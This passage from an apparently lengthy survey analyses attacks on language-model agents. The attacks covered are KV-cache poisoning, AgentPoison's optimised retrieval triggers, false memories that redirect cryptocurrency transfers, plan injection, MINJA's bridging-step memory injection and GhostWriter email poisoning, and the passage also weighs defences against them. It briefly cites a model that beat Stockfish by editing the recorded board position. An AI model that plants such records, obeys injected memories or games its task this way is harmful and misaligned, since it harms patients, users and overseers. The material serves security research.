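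An attacker can therefore send a request that puts crafted text before a passage other people also use, such as a company's FAQ. The server caches the passage. When another user's request contains the same passage, the server may reuse cached entries influenced by the attacker's text, even though that text does not appear in the victim's request.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions with three models of about 8 billion parameters, giving the attacker an identical copy of the model to prepare the attack on. They report an average success rate of 94%, which matches the average share of answers in their main results that changed at all. The share that changed to the attacker's chosen wrong answer averages about 90%. Recomputing a tenth of the reused entries, as some servers do to preserve accuracy, reduced the success rate only slightly.

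The attack requires a server that reuses cache entries regardless of their position and shares them between users, and a victim who asks about the right passage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary prefix caches are secure, which is true against this attack but not against bit flips. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which reasoning the model wrote still has an influence after the system discards it.

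### Perturbing activations to train a safer model

Developers sometimes alter a model's activations during training without supposing that an attacker could do so. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains it to handle them. The search misses some failures, because the number of possible inputs is enormous. Latent adversarial training perturbs an internal layer instead. Its objective can be written as

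min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Here f is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, g is the rest, and θ is the weights of both. L measures how far the output is from the desired output y. The inner step finds the most harmful change δ to the activations within the limit ε, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce its harm.

Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that searching for harmful activations is an easier version of searching for harmful inputs, because an input can do harm only through the activations it produces. If a model behaves well under every change of size up to ε to a layer, it also behaves well on any input that shifts the layer by no more than ε, including inputs nobody thought to test. The reverse doesn't hold, because some of these changes correspond to no possible input. Training may therefore target failures that could never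 occur. An unusual input may also shift the activations by more than ε, and in practice the search for harmful activations is approximate and may miss the worst change.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that latent adversarial training made models more robust to hidden backdoors and new kinds of attack without using examples of either in training. The tests covered vision, language understanding and text generation. The paper also reports that techniques meant to make a model robust sometimes left it more vulnerable to new kinds of failure.

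More recent work offers little support. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how the method affects a model's internal representation of refusing a request, and describes a variant that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. A better representation would not by itself show that fewer attacks succeed.

### Which footholds are plausible?

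None of these studies documents an attack on a service in use, so any judgement must rest on what the experiments required. *HijackKV* requires the least, because its attacker is an ordinary user with no other access to the server. The operator chooses the setting that determines whether the attack is possible.

Bit flips require the attacker to run a program on the machine that runs the model. Customers of a chat service normally just send text, so this is more plausible where a cloud company rents parts of one machine to several customers. Such an attacker may have better options than attacking the cache. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer to gain read and write access to any part of a graphics processor's memory, and then to gain higher privileges on the main computer. With that access, an attacker could read other users' prompts or change the model's weights. Attacking the cache makes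 most sense for someone whose bit flips are too few or too badly placed to take over the machine.

An attacker who has compromised the host can already read prompts and replace answers, so the earlier argument that write access makes subtle attacks unnecessary applies here too. The hardware that Ganesh and colleagues mention, where a protected processor sends the cache through less trusted components, might be an exception. An intruder in those components might be able to alter the cache but not the final answer. Ganesh and colleagues did not test an attack on such a system.

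People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can change any activation, but this affects only their own copy. They could also retrain the model or edit its output by hand. The copy is useful against other people's systems mainly for preparing attacks, as in *CacheTrap* and *HijackKV*.

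## Who could write directly to a language-model agent's memory?

Long-term memory is often easier to tamper with than a cache, because it sits in a database or file that employees, hosting companies and other programs may have permission to change. Anyone with that permission can falsify the agent's history without interacting with the agent. The effect depends partly on whether the agent searches its memory for relevant records or loads its recent history automatically.

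### A trigger that retrieves the attacker's records

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked agents that search their memory for similar past requests. Each record in memory pairs an old request with its solution. An embedding model turns requests into vectors, and the agent retrieves the k records whose requests are closest to the new one. The language model then uses these records as worked examples.

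The attacker adds a few records to the agent's memory. Each contains an ordinary request with a trigger (a short phrase) inserted, followed by a solution that shows the action the attacker wants. For the attack to succeed, the agent has to retrieve these records when a later request contains the trigger, and the language model has to follow their example. Requests without the trigger should work as before, as with backdoors planted during training.

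An example with invented numbers shows how the first condition works. Suppose an embedding model produces vectors of three numbers. The first reflects how much a text is about prescriptions, the second how much it is about laboratory tests, and the third is close to zero in ordinary text. Two genuine records, one about a prescription and one about a laboratory test, have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The trigger makes the third number large, so the attacker's record, a prescription request with the trigger, has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

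| New request | Vector | Prescription record | Laboratory record | Attacker's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About both subjects, no trigger | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| The same, with trigger | (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| About laboratory tests, with trigger | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

An agent that retrieves one record picks the genuine prescription record in the first row and the attacker's record in the other two. The scores in the last row are close because the attacker's record is about the wrong subject. If the trigger contributed only 0.6 and the subject 0.8, the laboratory request would score 0.36 against the attacker's record and 0.80 against the genuine one.

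The attacker therefore needs a strong trigger. Chen and colleagues search for one that minimises

−(average of ‖E(q ⊕ x) − cₙ‖) + λ·(average of ‖E(q ⊕ x) − Ē‖)

where q ⊕ x is a request q with the trigger x inserted, E is the embedding model, cₙ are the centres of clusters of ordinary records, and Ē is the average vector of the triggered requests. The first term favours triggers that move requests away from ordinary records. The second favours triggers that bring all triggered requests close together, and λ sets the balance. The search replaces one token of the trigger at a time. It prefers candidates that read fairly naturally and that lead the language model to the target action.

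Removing the first term cut retrieval on a question-answering agent from 65.5% to 25.5%. The check on the target action was less useful, and removing it raised the attack's end-to-end success on a health-records agent from 58.3% to 83.6%.

### Three agents and three success rates

Chen and colleagues tested three agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements, and the attacker wants the car to stop suddenly. ReAct-StrategyQA answers questions using Wikipedia passages, and the attacker wants a wrong or unhelpful answer. EHRAgent answers questions about patient records by writing code, and the attacker wants it to delete patient data. The results below are for GPT-3.5 with one of the two embedding models tried on each agent.

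| Agent | Records in memory | Poisoned records added | Retrieval | Target action, once retrieved | End-to-end effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 | 20 (0.09%) | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% |
| ReAct-StrategyQA | 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | 65.5% | 73.6% | 58.6% |
| EHRAgent | 700 | 2 (0.29%) | 98.9% | 97.9% | 58.3% |

Retrieval counts as a success only if every retrieved record is poisoned. The next column covers the agent's decision, and the last covers the result, such as a command that deletes data. EHRAgent almost always announced the deletion but issued the command in only 58.3% of tests.

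Averaged over all the models and embedding models, retrieval succeeded 81.2% of the time and the end-to-end attack 62.6%. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim an average success rate above 80%, but only the retrieval rate is that high. They also claim a poisoning rate below 0.1%, but two records in 700 is nearly 0.3%. EHRAgent's designers start it with four records. Chen and colleagues enlarged its memory because almost every attack they compared worked against such a small one, so a newly installed agent may be easier to attack than their results suggest.

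The end-to-end success rates for ReAct-StrategyQA probably include some mistakes the agent would have made without an attack. In one test with Llama 3, a rival attack called BadChain had a retrieval success rate of only 1.2% but an end-to-end success rate of 45.1%. Retrieving a mixture of poisoned and genuine records might explain part of the gap, but the same agent answered only 51.0% of questions correctly when it wasn't under attack.

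The attack also works on models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* to test a defence. With no defence, EHRAgent running on GPT-5.4-mini retrieved the poisoned records and deleted data in every test, on two sets of patient records. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent also retrieved the poisoned records every time, but it chose to delete data in 83% of tests on the first set and 81% on the second, and the complete attack succeeded in only 62.5% and 37.5%. Both are small models, and the Claude percentages for the first set are all consistent with a test of only 24 questions.

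### What AgentPoison presupposes

The attack as Chen and colleagues describe it needs four things.

- The attacker can add records to the memory or knowledge base.
- The attacker has the embedding model's weights, which the search uses to compute gradients.
- The attacker has typical records and requests to compare triggers against, and can test the language model's responses.
- Someone later sends the agent a request that contains the trigger.

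The paper relaxes the second assumption, that the attacker can inspect the agent's embedding model. Chen and colleagues optimised triggers on each of five embedding models and tried them on the others and on an OpenAI model that outsiders can use but not inspect. The triggers generally still worked, and they transferred best between models trained in similar ways. An attacker could therefore prepare a trigger on a public embedding model and use it against a private one.

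This relaxes neither the first nor the last. The threat model covers how the attacker reaches the database, but not how the trigger gets into someone else's request. In the experiments, the researchers added it themselves. The trigger for EHRAgent was two unrelated words that a doctor would be very unlikely to type. The exact wording does not always matter, since rephrasing the trigger lowered retrieval on Agent-Driver only from 80.0% to 66.0%. But when software rephrased the whole request to EHRAgent, end-to-end success fell to 17.0%.

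An attacker could send the triggering request themselves, but they would then need an account as well as access to the database. The victims would be other people, such as the patients whose records disappear. The attacker could instead control some text that the victim's software includes in requests, such as a form field, but this is also an additional kind of access.

### The history of a trading agent

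An attacker needs neither a trigger nor an embedding model if the agent loads its history without running a search. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for "Web3" agents, which trade and transfer cryptocurrency. ElizaOS keeps its entire conversation history in an external database. All users and connected applications share this history, and the agent regularly adds past exchanges to its context.

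Patlan and colleagues say an attacker might gain write access to the database through badly set permissions, a compromised system, or a position inside the organisation. They add that many ElizaOS agents use online storage. To show what write access allows, they inserted a false entry telling the agent to send all future transfers to the attacker's address. When a user then asked for a transfer to an address of their own, the agent sent the tokens to the attacker instead. They also planted records through ordinary chat messages, without access to the database.

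This was a single demonstration on a test network, where tokens have no real value. The paper also reports a transfer of real funds, but that came from an ordinary prompt injection in a social-media reply and did not involve memory.

For a larger comparison, the researchers built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks. They placed the same malicious requests either in a tool's output or in a passage that the agent supposedly retrieved from memory. The table shows attack success rates on the trading tasks under a standard system prompt, one with security warnings, and one that requires the user to confirm any transaction before it is made.

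| Model and system prompt | Malicious text in tool output | Malicious text in memory | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 75% | 96% | 68 of 78 |
| GPT-4o, warnings | 22% | 74% | 71 of 78 |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 4% | 44% | 11 of 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 1% | 74% | 74 of 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, warnings | Under 1% | 57% | 73 of 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, confirmation | Under 1% | 36% | 61 of 78 |

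Across all three groups of tasks, memory attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 55.1% of the time, while attacks through tool output succeeded about 1% of the time. Patlan and colleagues conclude that models rely too readily on their own history. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the two conditions differed in more than where the text was stored. In a transcript printed in the paper, the retrieved memory arrives in a message labelled as the user's, and a model should normally follow its user's instructions. The text in tool output also came wrapped in a conspicuous "important message". The researchers chose this wrapper because it had worked best in earlier tests, but a newer model may have learned to recognise it.

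CrAIBench also measures only the last stage of an attack, because it puts the false memory directly into the model's context. The attacker never has to get the memory stored or retrieved, whereas Yang and colleagues leave storage and retrieval to the memory system. GPT-4o's low rate under the confirmation prompt is also weak evidence of security, since the agent completed only 11 of 78 tasks when nobody attacked it.

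### Editing the plan of a web agent

In a second study, *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) examined agents that browse the web for a user. One of them, Agent-E, keeps nothing from one session to the next. At the start of a task, its planner writes a list of steps, and another part of the agent carries them out in the browser. The attacker adds a step to this list, an attack the paper calls plan injection.

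An added step succeeded far more often when it resembled something the planner might have written. Each success rate for the four goals below comes from 15 cases, each run five times on Agent-E with GPT-4o.

| Attacker's goal | Success when the added step fits the user's task |
|---|---|
| Make the agent express a chosen opinion | 94.7% |
| Advertise a product | 78.7% |
| Send private data to an outside site | 35.6% |
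| Give a wrong answer to a factual question | 18.7% |

When the attacker added steps unrelated to the user's task, the attack never obtained private data. It succeeded 53.3% of the time when the attacker linked the task to the theft through a plausible intermediate step, such as looking up the user's address to find a nearby restaurant.

The researchers also tested 45 tasks on real websites. With no defences, plan injection and ordinary prompt injection both extracted private data more than 80% of the time. Warnings in the system prompt and markers around web content stopped most prompt injections, but plan injection still succeeded 46% of the time. The same kind of attack on another agent, Browser-use, succeeded 63% of the time. Patlan and colleagues attribute the difference to Agent-E's planner, which can reject steps that don't fit the task. But their ElizaOS paper describes Browser-use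 as having a planner too, so this explanation is doubtful unless they tested different versions.

The paper calls its threat model the weakest form of context manipulation because the attacker cannot change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. But the attacker needs very strong access to the agent's plan. Agent-E's plan exists only while the agent is working, so the attacker has to reach it during the session, after the planner has written it. In the website tests, a language model also composed each attack after reading the user's request and the agent's progress, so a real attacker would need live read and write access to do the same. That access is close to what someone would need to rewrite a game-playing agent's frame stack, and it is much harder to get than a password to a database of old conversations.

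### Adding, changing and deleting

AgentPoison's attacker only adds records, so they need a trigger to make the agent retrieve those records instead of the genuine ones, which remain in memory. An attacker who can change a genuine record has an easier task. In the example above, they could replace the prescription record's solution and leave its request and vector unchanged. The agent would then retrieve the false solution for ordinary prescription requests, so the attacker would need neither a trigger nor knowledge of the embedding model.

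Deleting a memory record can do harm even if no false text is added. If an assistant's memory contains a note that a patient is allergic to penicillin, removing the note may be enough to cause a dangerous recommendation. A filter that looks for malicious records would miss this attack because there is no malicious record to find. Neither AgentPoison nor the two studies by Patlan and colleagues measure the effects of deletion.

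Adding records is easier to hide than changing or deleting them for other reasons too. A working agent adds records all the time, so one more looks normal, whereas a comparison with yesterday's backup would reveal a changed or missing record. For Agent-Driver, Chen and colleagues used genuine cases in which stopping had been the right decision and added only the trigger, so a person checking those records for bad driving would find none. A changed record also affects everyone whose request retrieves it, so somebody may soon complain. With a trigger, the attacker can control when the added records take effect.

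Some databases accept new records but never alter old ones. This rules out changing and deleting but leaves AgentPoison untouched.

### Who has this access?

Several people and programs may have legitimate direct access to an agent's memory store, or may gain access to it. Torres and colleagues call attackers with such access impractical, which is fair for a stranger who knows only the agent's email address.

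| Who | Can add | Can change or delete | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who administers the database | Yes | Yes | Access logs and colleagues |
| Intruder with a stolen login | If the login allows writing | If the login allows it | Detection, and little knowledge of the agent |
| Editor of a shared knowledge base | Yes | Often | Other editors |
| Outside company that hosts the memory | Yes | Yes | The damage to its business if caught |
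| Malicious software on the user's device | If the history is stored there | If the history is stored there | Usually reaches one user at a time |

Employees fit AgentPoison's assumptions best. An administrator can look up which embedding model the agent uses, read its ordinary records, and often use the agent, which lets them send the trigger themselves. They might be able to alter the agent's code instead, but companies commonly require a second person to approve code changes, while few people would read through thousands of memory records.

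What an intruder can do depends on which login they have stolen. As evidence that the threat is practical, Patlan and colleagues cite a publicly accessible database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek, which exposed chat histories and access keys. Outsiders could read the data, but the paper does not mention anyone altering it. A second case they cite is closer to write access: attackers changed the files that serve as system prompts for cryptocurrency agents. An intruder who can do that may not need to change the memory, although Patlan and colleagues argue that a false memory is harder to notice because it takes effect only in certain situations.

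An attacker can write to a shared knowledge base without breaking in, and Chen and colleagues give the example of editing Wikipedia. This is realistic for an agent that retrieves Wikipedia passages, provided the edit survives until someone copies the page into the agent's knowledge base. Survival is difficult for a passage containing an odd trigger phrase, which other editors are likely to remove. Editing Wikipedia does not help against EHRAgent, whose records are its own past cases.

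An outside memory provider has more power than any of these. It stores the records and may also run the embedding model, in which case the white-box assumption holds. The provider has little reason to attack its own customers, but an employee or someone who breaks into its systems might, and a single break-in could give access to the memories of many customers' agents.

Client software varies more than the other cases. Patlan and colleagues note that services such as ChatGPT and Claude keep conversation histories on their own servers, while many agents store them on the user's device or with another company. They mention unprotected local files and compromised browser extensions. An extension that can read and change web pages can already steal data or click buttons as the user, so it has little need to falsify a memory. A false memory would still be useful to the attacker if it remained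 after the user removed the extension. The user can also edit a local history, which matters if the agent acts for someone else. For example, a customer could get a refund from a shop's assistant by adding a manager's approval to their copy of the conversation.

Other agents may also have write access. Patlan and colleagues warn that when several agents share a memory, an agent controlled by an attacker could overwrite what the others remember. They compare this to an experiment in which a language model beat the chess program Stockfish by changing the recorded board position in a file it already had permission to edit.

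## Can an ordinary user plant records that affect other users?

Someone with a normal account usually can't edit an agent's memory database, but the agent adds a record to it each time it saves their request and its answer. If all users share one memory, the agent may later use that record when answering someone else. MINJA, a memory injection attack that Dong and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, exploits this. An earlier version of the paper was titled *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*.

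### How the agent comes to write the false record

The attacker picks a victim term and a target term, such as two patients' ID numbers in a hospital, and tries to make the agent look up the second patient's data whenever a doctor asks about the first. The ideal record pairs an ordinary question about the first patient with an answer that uses the second patient's data. AgentPoison's attacker could put such a record straight into the database. In MINJA, the agent has to produce the answer itself, and nothing in an ordinary question about the first patient would lead it to use the second patient's data.

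The attacker therefore adds a note to the question that gives a false reason for treating the two patients as one, such as a change in where the hospital keeps the data. The agent repeats this reason at the start of its reasoning and then answers from the wrong patient's data. Dong and colleagues call these repeated statements "bridging steps" because they connect the question to an answer that would otherwise make no sense.

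The agent saves this exchange, but the saved question still contains the attacker's note. The note makes the question less similar to what a doctor would type, so the agent is less likely to retrieve it. The attacker therefore repeats the question several times, shortening the note each time, a technique called progressive shortening. The agent retrieves its earlier answers as worked examples and copies their reasoning, even as the note that first prompted that reasoning disappears. By the last round, the agent has saved a normal-looking question with a false answer.

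Shortening may matter less than the bridging steps. In a test on three pairs of drugs, leaving out shortening reduced the injection success rate from 93.3% to 75.6%, but the attack success rate only from 87.8% to 82.2%.

### Injection success and attack success

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. EHRAgent, the health-records agent that AgentPoison also attacked, ran on two sets of real patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP shops in WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products from Amazon. The researchers built the third agent to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. They used nine victim–target pairs in each setting.

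| Agent and data | Attacker's aim | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | Use the wrong patient's data | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | Substitute one drug for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, WebShop | Buy a different product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, WebShop | The same | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | Give a wrong letter | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
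| Question answering, MMLU | The same | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

An injection succeeds if the agent produces the attacker's reasoning in reply to the attacker's own question. An attack succeeds if the agent later produces that reasoning in reply to a different question that mentions the victim term. An attack is harder than an injection because the agent has to retrieve the false record for a question the attacker didn't write.

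Injection succeeded more than 95% of the time in every setting, but attack success exceeded 70% in only three of the six. These figures are averages, and attack success varied widely between victims. For one MMLU term the attack worked on 3 of 10 questions, and for another on all 10.

The MMLU attack would also be easy to spot. It shifts the answer four letters along the alphabet, so when the options are A to D, the agent always gives a letter that isn't one of them. This shows that the agent copies bad reasoning, but a real attacker would want an answer that looks right. The attack also reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions by 10 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points in the other settings.

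### What MINJA takes for granted

MINJA works only if users share the agent's memory or the attacker can pass as the victim. Dong and colleagues suggest that attackers could disguise their identity, but an ordinary user's account does not allow this.

The attack also requires the agent to save its own answers and reuse them as examples. In the paper's general description, the user's feedback decides whether the agent saves a record. This doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker is the user during the injection and can approve the false answer. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent saved every record because their users had no way to judge the answers.

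The agents' memories held few legitimate records that could be retrieved instead of the poisoned ones. EHRAgent started with four legitimate records, and the other two agents started with none. During the attack, other users sent 50 harmless requests (30 for the question-answering agent), none of which concerned the victim term. The attacker sent 15 questions about each patient, each in five versions with a progressively shorter note. Nearly every version worked, so if EHRAgent saved them all, its memory held about 75 poisoned records and 54 legitimate ones.

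Finally, the victim has to ask something similar to what the attacker asked. The test questions were new to the agent, but they came from the same datasets as the attacker's and always contained the victim term. Doctors typing in their own words might ask more varied questions. MINJA worked about equally well with the six embedding models that Dong and colleagues tried.

They also varied the number of harmless requests, using three victim–target pairs from each dataset.

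| Attack success | 25 harmless requests | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| RAP, WebShop (GPT-4o) | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Quadrupling the number of harmless requests more than halved the attack's success on MIMIC-III but had little effect in the other two settings. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and similar across patients, so a record about another patient can match the victim's question as closely as the poisoned record does.

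### When memory already contains the truth

None of those harmless requests were about the victim, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, a January 2026 study, tested a version of MINJA on a health-records agent whose memory already contained correct answers about the victim. The memory held six legitimate records, of which four were general health queries and two were about the victim. The experiment used one pair of patients, one question from the victim's doctor and 50 wordings of the attacker's note.

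| Legitimate records at the start | Attacker's records | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Up to 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

In the first row, the agent had only the attacker's records to retrieve. Six legitimate records were enough to stop almost every attack. Doubling the number of poisoned records didn't help the attacker, but having the agent retrieve more records did. In the last row, the agent retrieved all ten records in its memory. GPT-4o-mini still gave the attacker's answer less often than in the first row, presumably because it also saw the six legitimate ones.

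These results probably understate what MINJA can do. Judging by the examples in the paper, the attacker shortened the note but never removed it from a saved question, whereas Dong and colleagues' attacker would have gone on to save a question without it. The agent measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so every leftover character of the note made the poisoned record less similar to another user's question.

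The January paper's injection rates are not comparable with theirs either. For GPT-4o-mini, it seems to count an injection as successful when a poisoned record is retrieved for the victim's question. This rate fell from 100% to 27% once memory held legitimate records. For Llama, it describes the rate as the share of poisoned requests that the agent accepts, which stayed near 100%. Some figures, including the 6.67% that the table rounds to 7%, are impossible with exactly 50 trials, so some runs may be missing.

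### One poisoned record among 5, and among 500

How well legitimate records protect against a poisoned one can depend on how many are relevant to the request. Suppose an agent retrieves four records for each request, and its memory contains five relevant ones, one of them poisoned. If the agent chose among these at random, it would retrieve the poisoned record 80% of the time. With 500 relevant records, still only one of them poisoned, the figure would be 0.8%.

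But agents choose records by their similarity to the request, so an agent retrieves the poisoned record whenever fewer than four legitimate records match better. Whether that happens depends on how closely the attacker has anticipated the victim's request. The table is based on the assumption that each legitimate record has the same independent chance of matching better than the poisoned one.

| Chance that a given legitimate record is the better match | Retrieved when 1 of 5 is poisoned | Better matches to expect among 499 legitimate records | Retrieved when 1 of 500 is poisoned |
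|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | About 250 | Almost never |
| 1% | Almost always | About 5 | 27% |
| 0.1% | Almost always | About 0.5 | 99.8% |

In the first row, the poisoned record is only an average match for the victim's query, so it is unlikely to be retrieved from a large memory. In the last row, the attacker has written almost exactly what the victim asks, so 499 legitimate records make almost no difference. Progressive shortening is meant to move an attack from the first row towards the last.

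The January study argues that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack, but the difficulty depends on what those records are about. If many doctors ask similar questions about the same patient, the agent may retrieve their records instead of the poisoned one. A million records about other patients may offer little protection, unless the questions are so similar that the agent hardly distinguishes between patients, as may have happened with MIMIC-III. A newly admitted patient has few records, so they are an easier target than the size of the database suggests.

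An attacker can also plant more than one record, within the service's request limits, and can do so shortly before the victim is likely to ask. But an attack can fail even when the agent retrieves a planted record. Yang and colleagues, whose attacker works through tool results, found that in four of their five memory systems only about a quarter of retrievals changed what the agent did.

### What the defences cost

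The January study also tested a two-layer defence. A guard checks each request and each answer for signs of an attack. Then a filter gives every candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, saves only those that score well, and lowers their scores as they age. The test used 101 poisoned requests, sent to agents running on two models.

With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 records, including harmless ones. This kept poisoned records out, but the agent lost the benefit of having a memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 records, and 54 of the accepted records were poisoned. All 82 had perfect scores, so the later check at retrieval would not have removed any of them.

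The filter's trust score partly depended on comparing the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a hospital could not supply. The paper reports only what entered memory, with no figures for how the defence changed attack success or the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions, although the researchers had planned to measure both.

Dong and colleagues tried a simpler defence, asking GPT-4o to flag suspicious requests. When they told it to look for claims that one patient's data was stored under another patient, it caught 131 of 135 attacks on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent. When they told it to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the shopping attacks and 123 of the MIMIC-III attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless MIMIC-III requests, which would make the agent close to useless for doctors.

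Giving each user a separate memory avoids the need to recognise attacks. *MemLeak* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reveal one user's stored information to another. Separating the memories, filtering records by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each blocked the leak. The same measures should keep an ordinary user's false records away from other users, though the study didn't test them against poisoning. A user may still misuse their own memory to get round limits on what they are permitted to do, as *FragFuse* (Rao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated.

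### Which products share memory between users?

Developers share memory because one user's experience can be useful to another. The January study gives the example of hospital staff who ask related questions. Sharing can cause errors even without an attacker. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents received preferences labelled with each user's name and were told not to copy other people's. They still sometimes applied the wrong person's preference, such as another programmer's naming convention.

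GitHub's Copilot Memory is the clearest example of a shipped product with shared memory. According to GitHub's documentation, the coding assistant stores facts about a repository (a project's collection of code) and shares them with everyone who uses Copilot Memory in that repository. Personal preferences stay with the user who created them. Since May 2026, the prompt for permission to store a memory has also shown whether it is a repository fact or a personal preference (GitHub, 2026).

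MINJA is harder to carry out against Copilot than against the agents that Dong and colleagues attacked. Copilot saves facts about a repository only in response to people with write access to the code, so a stranger with an ordinary account can't contribute. It deletes facts that go unused for 28 days. Each fact also comes with citations to the lines of code that support it, and the agent checks these before using the fact.

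When GitHub (2026) described the system in January, Copilot loaded a repository's most recent memories at the start of each session instead of searching for ones similar to the user's question. A newly planted fact would therefore have a good chance of being loaded, however many older ones there were, and an attacker would gain nothing by imitating the victim's question.

GitHub tested the citation check by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents noticed the contradictions in every case and corrected them. A malicious colleague could make a false memory harder to detect by writing code or comments that appear to support it and citing those. GitHub's account doesn't mention testing this.

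ChatGPT's shared projects may come closer to MINJA's conditions. OpenAI says collaborators in a shared project have the same files, instructions and conversation history. A setting called project-only memory lets a chat refer to other conversations in the same project. With that setting on, ChatGPT's replies to one member of a shared project could influence its replies to another. However, the attacker would need an invitation to the project, and OpenAI doesn't say that ChatGPT selects old answers as worked examples the way EHRAgent does.

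An ordinary user might also affect others in team workspaces built on open-source software. *MemPoison* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors through conversation, describes workspace agents in which any member's messages can affect later replies to the others, and links to the open-source application AnythingLLM. In a separate benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories changed between 55% and 67% of responses across ten undefended agents, and poison from user input did less damage than poison from tools or other agents.

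Dong and colleagues did not test MINJA on Copilot or ChatGPT. According to the products' documentation, both can share stored information between users, but only among people who have been given access to the same repository or project. An attacker is therefore more likely to be a colleague, or someone using a colleague's account, than a member of the public.

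## Can a web page, email or file put false content into memory?

An attacker with no account and no accomplice inside the organisation can still write a web page, email or file that an agent will read. The agent may then save the attacker's claim to its own memory. Researchers have made this work in the laboratory against many agents and models. It is harder to say how often it would work on a real user, because the agent has to open the attacker's content, save the claim, retrieve it for a later task and act on it.

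### The objection to earlier attacks

Torres and colleagues argue that earlier research assumed impractical attackers. AgentPoison's attacker writes to the memory store, while MINJA's talks to the agent directly, which for a personal assistant would require the user's login. Torres and colleagues consider an attacker who only supplies inputs, such as emails and calendar invitations, more realistic. That seems right for an assistant with one user, but it is less convincing for agents whose memory is shared between colleagues, because MINJA's attacker can then use their own account.

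They also criticise Zombie Agents, an earlier attack through web pages, because it needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop it.

The GhostWriter attack takes a single email. The attacker guesses a request that the user will make later, writes an email containing false information relevant to it, and rewords the email until its embedding is close to those of typical emails on the subject. The attacker can do this with a public collection of emails, without knowing which embedding model the agent uses.

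Torres and colleagues tested GhostWriter on five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS), each with four language models. The agents first processed a simulated working week of 32 emails and invitations, so their memories weren't empty. Across 16 scenarios, the agents stored the false content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

The 98% storage rate mostly reflects how these systems work. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform a message before saving it, failed to store the false content in some cases. The retrieval rate was also high, averaging about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the user's test request was always the kind the attacker had prepared for. The paper describes the 60% as activation "after retrieval". If that figure excludes failed retrievals, the complete attack succeeded less than 60% of the time.

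Getting text into memory was not enough to make an attack effective. The researchers also sent the agents a standard prompt-injection text from AgentDojo, a security benchmark. The agents stored it about as often as they stored GhostWriter's messages, but it affected at most 16.7% of later sessions because it was not written to match a later request.

All five agents were research systems that Torres and colleagues had adapted for office work. The researchers say that no memory agent built for personal assistance was available. This is debatable, since the open-source agent OpenClaw is presented as one. Dash and colleagues attacked OpenClaw and a similar agent, HERMES, in a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop.

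### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, or ways that such agents save content to memory. The channels differ in what starts a write and what determines its content.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself |
| System-prompt policy | Content that seems to fit a standing rule, such as "save useful information" | The model's judgement |
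| Compaction | The conversation reaches a length limit, or the session ends | The model's summary of the conversation |
| Experience into procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task, recovers from an error or receives a correction | The model's judgement that the steps are worth reusing |

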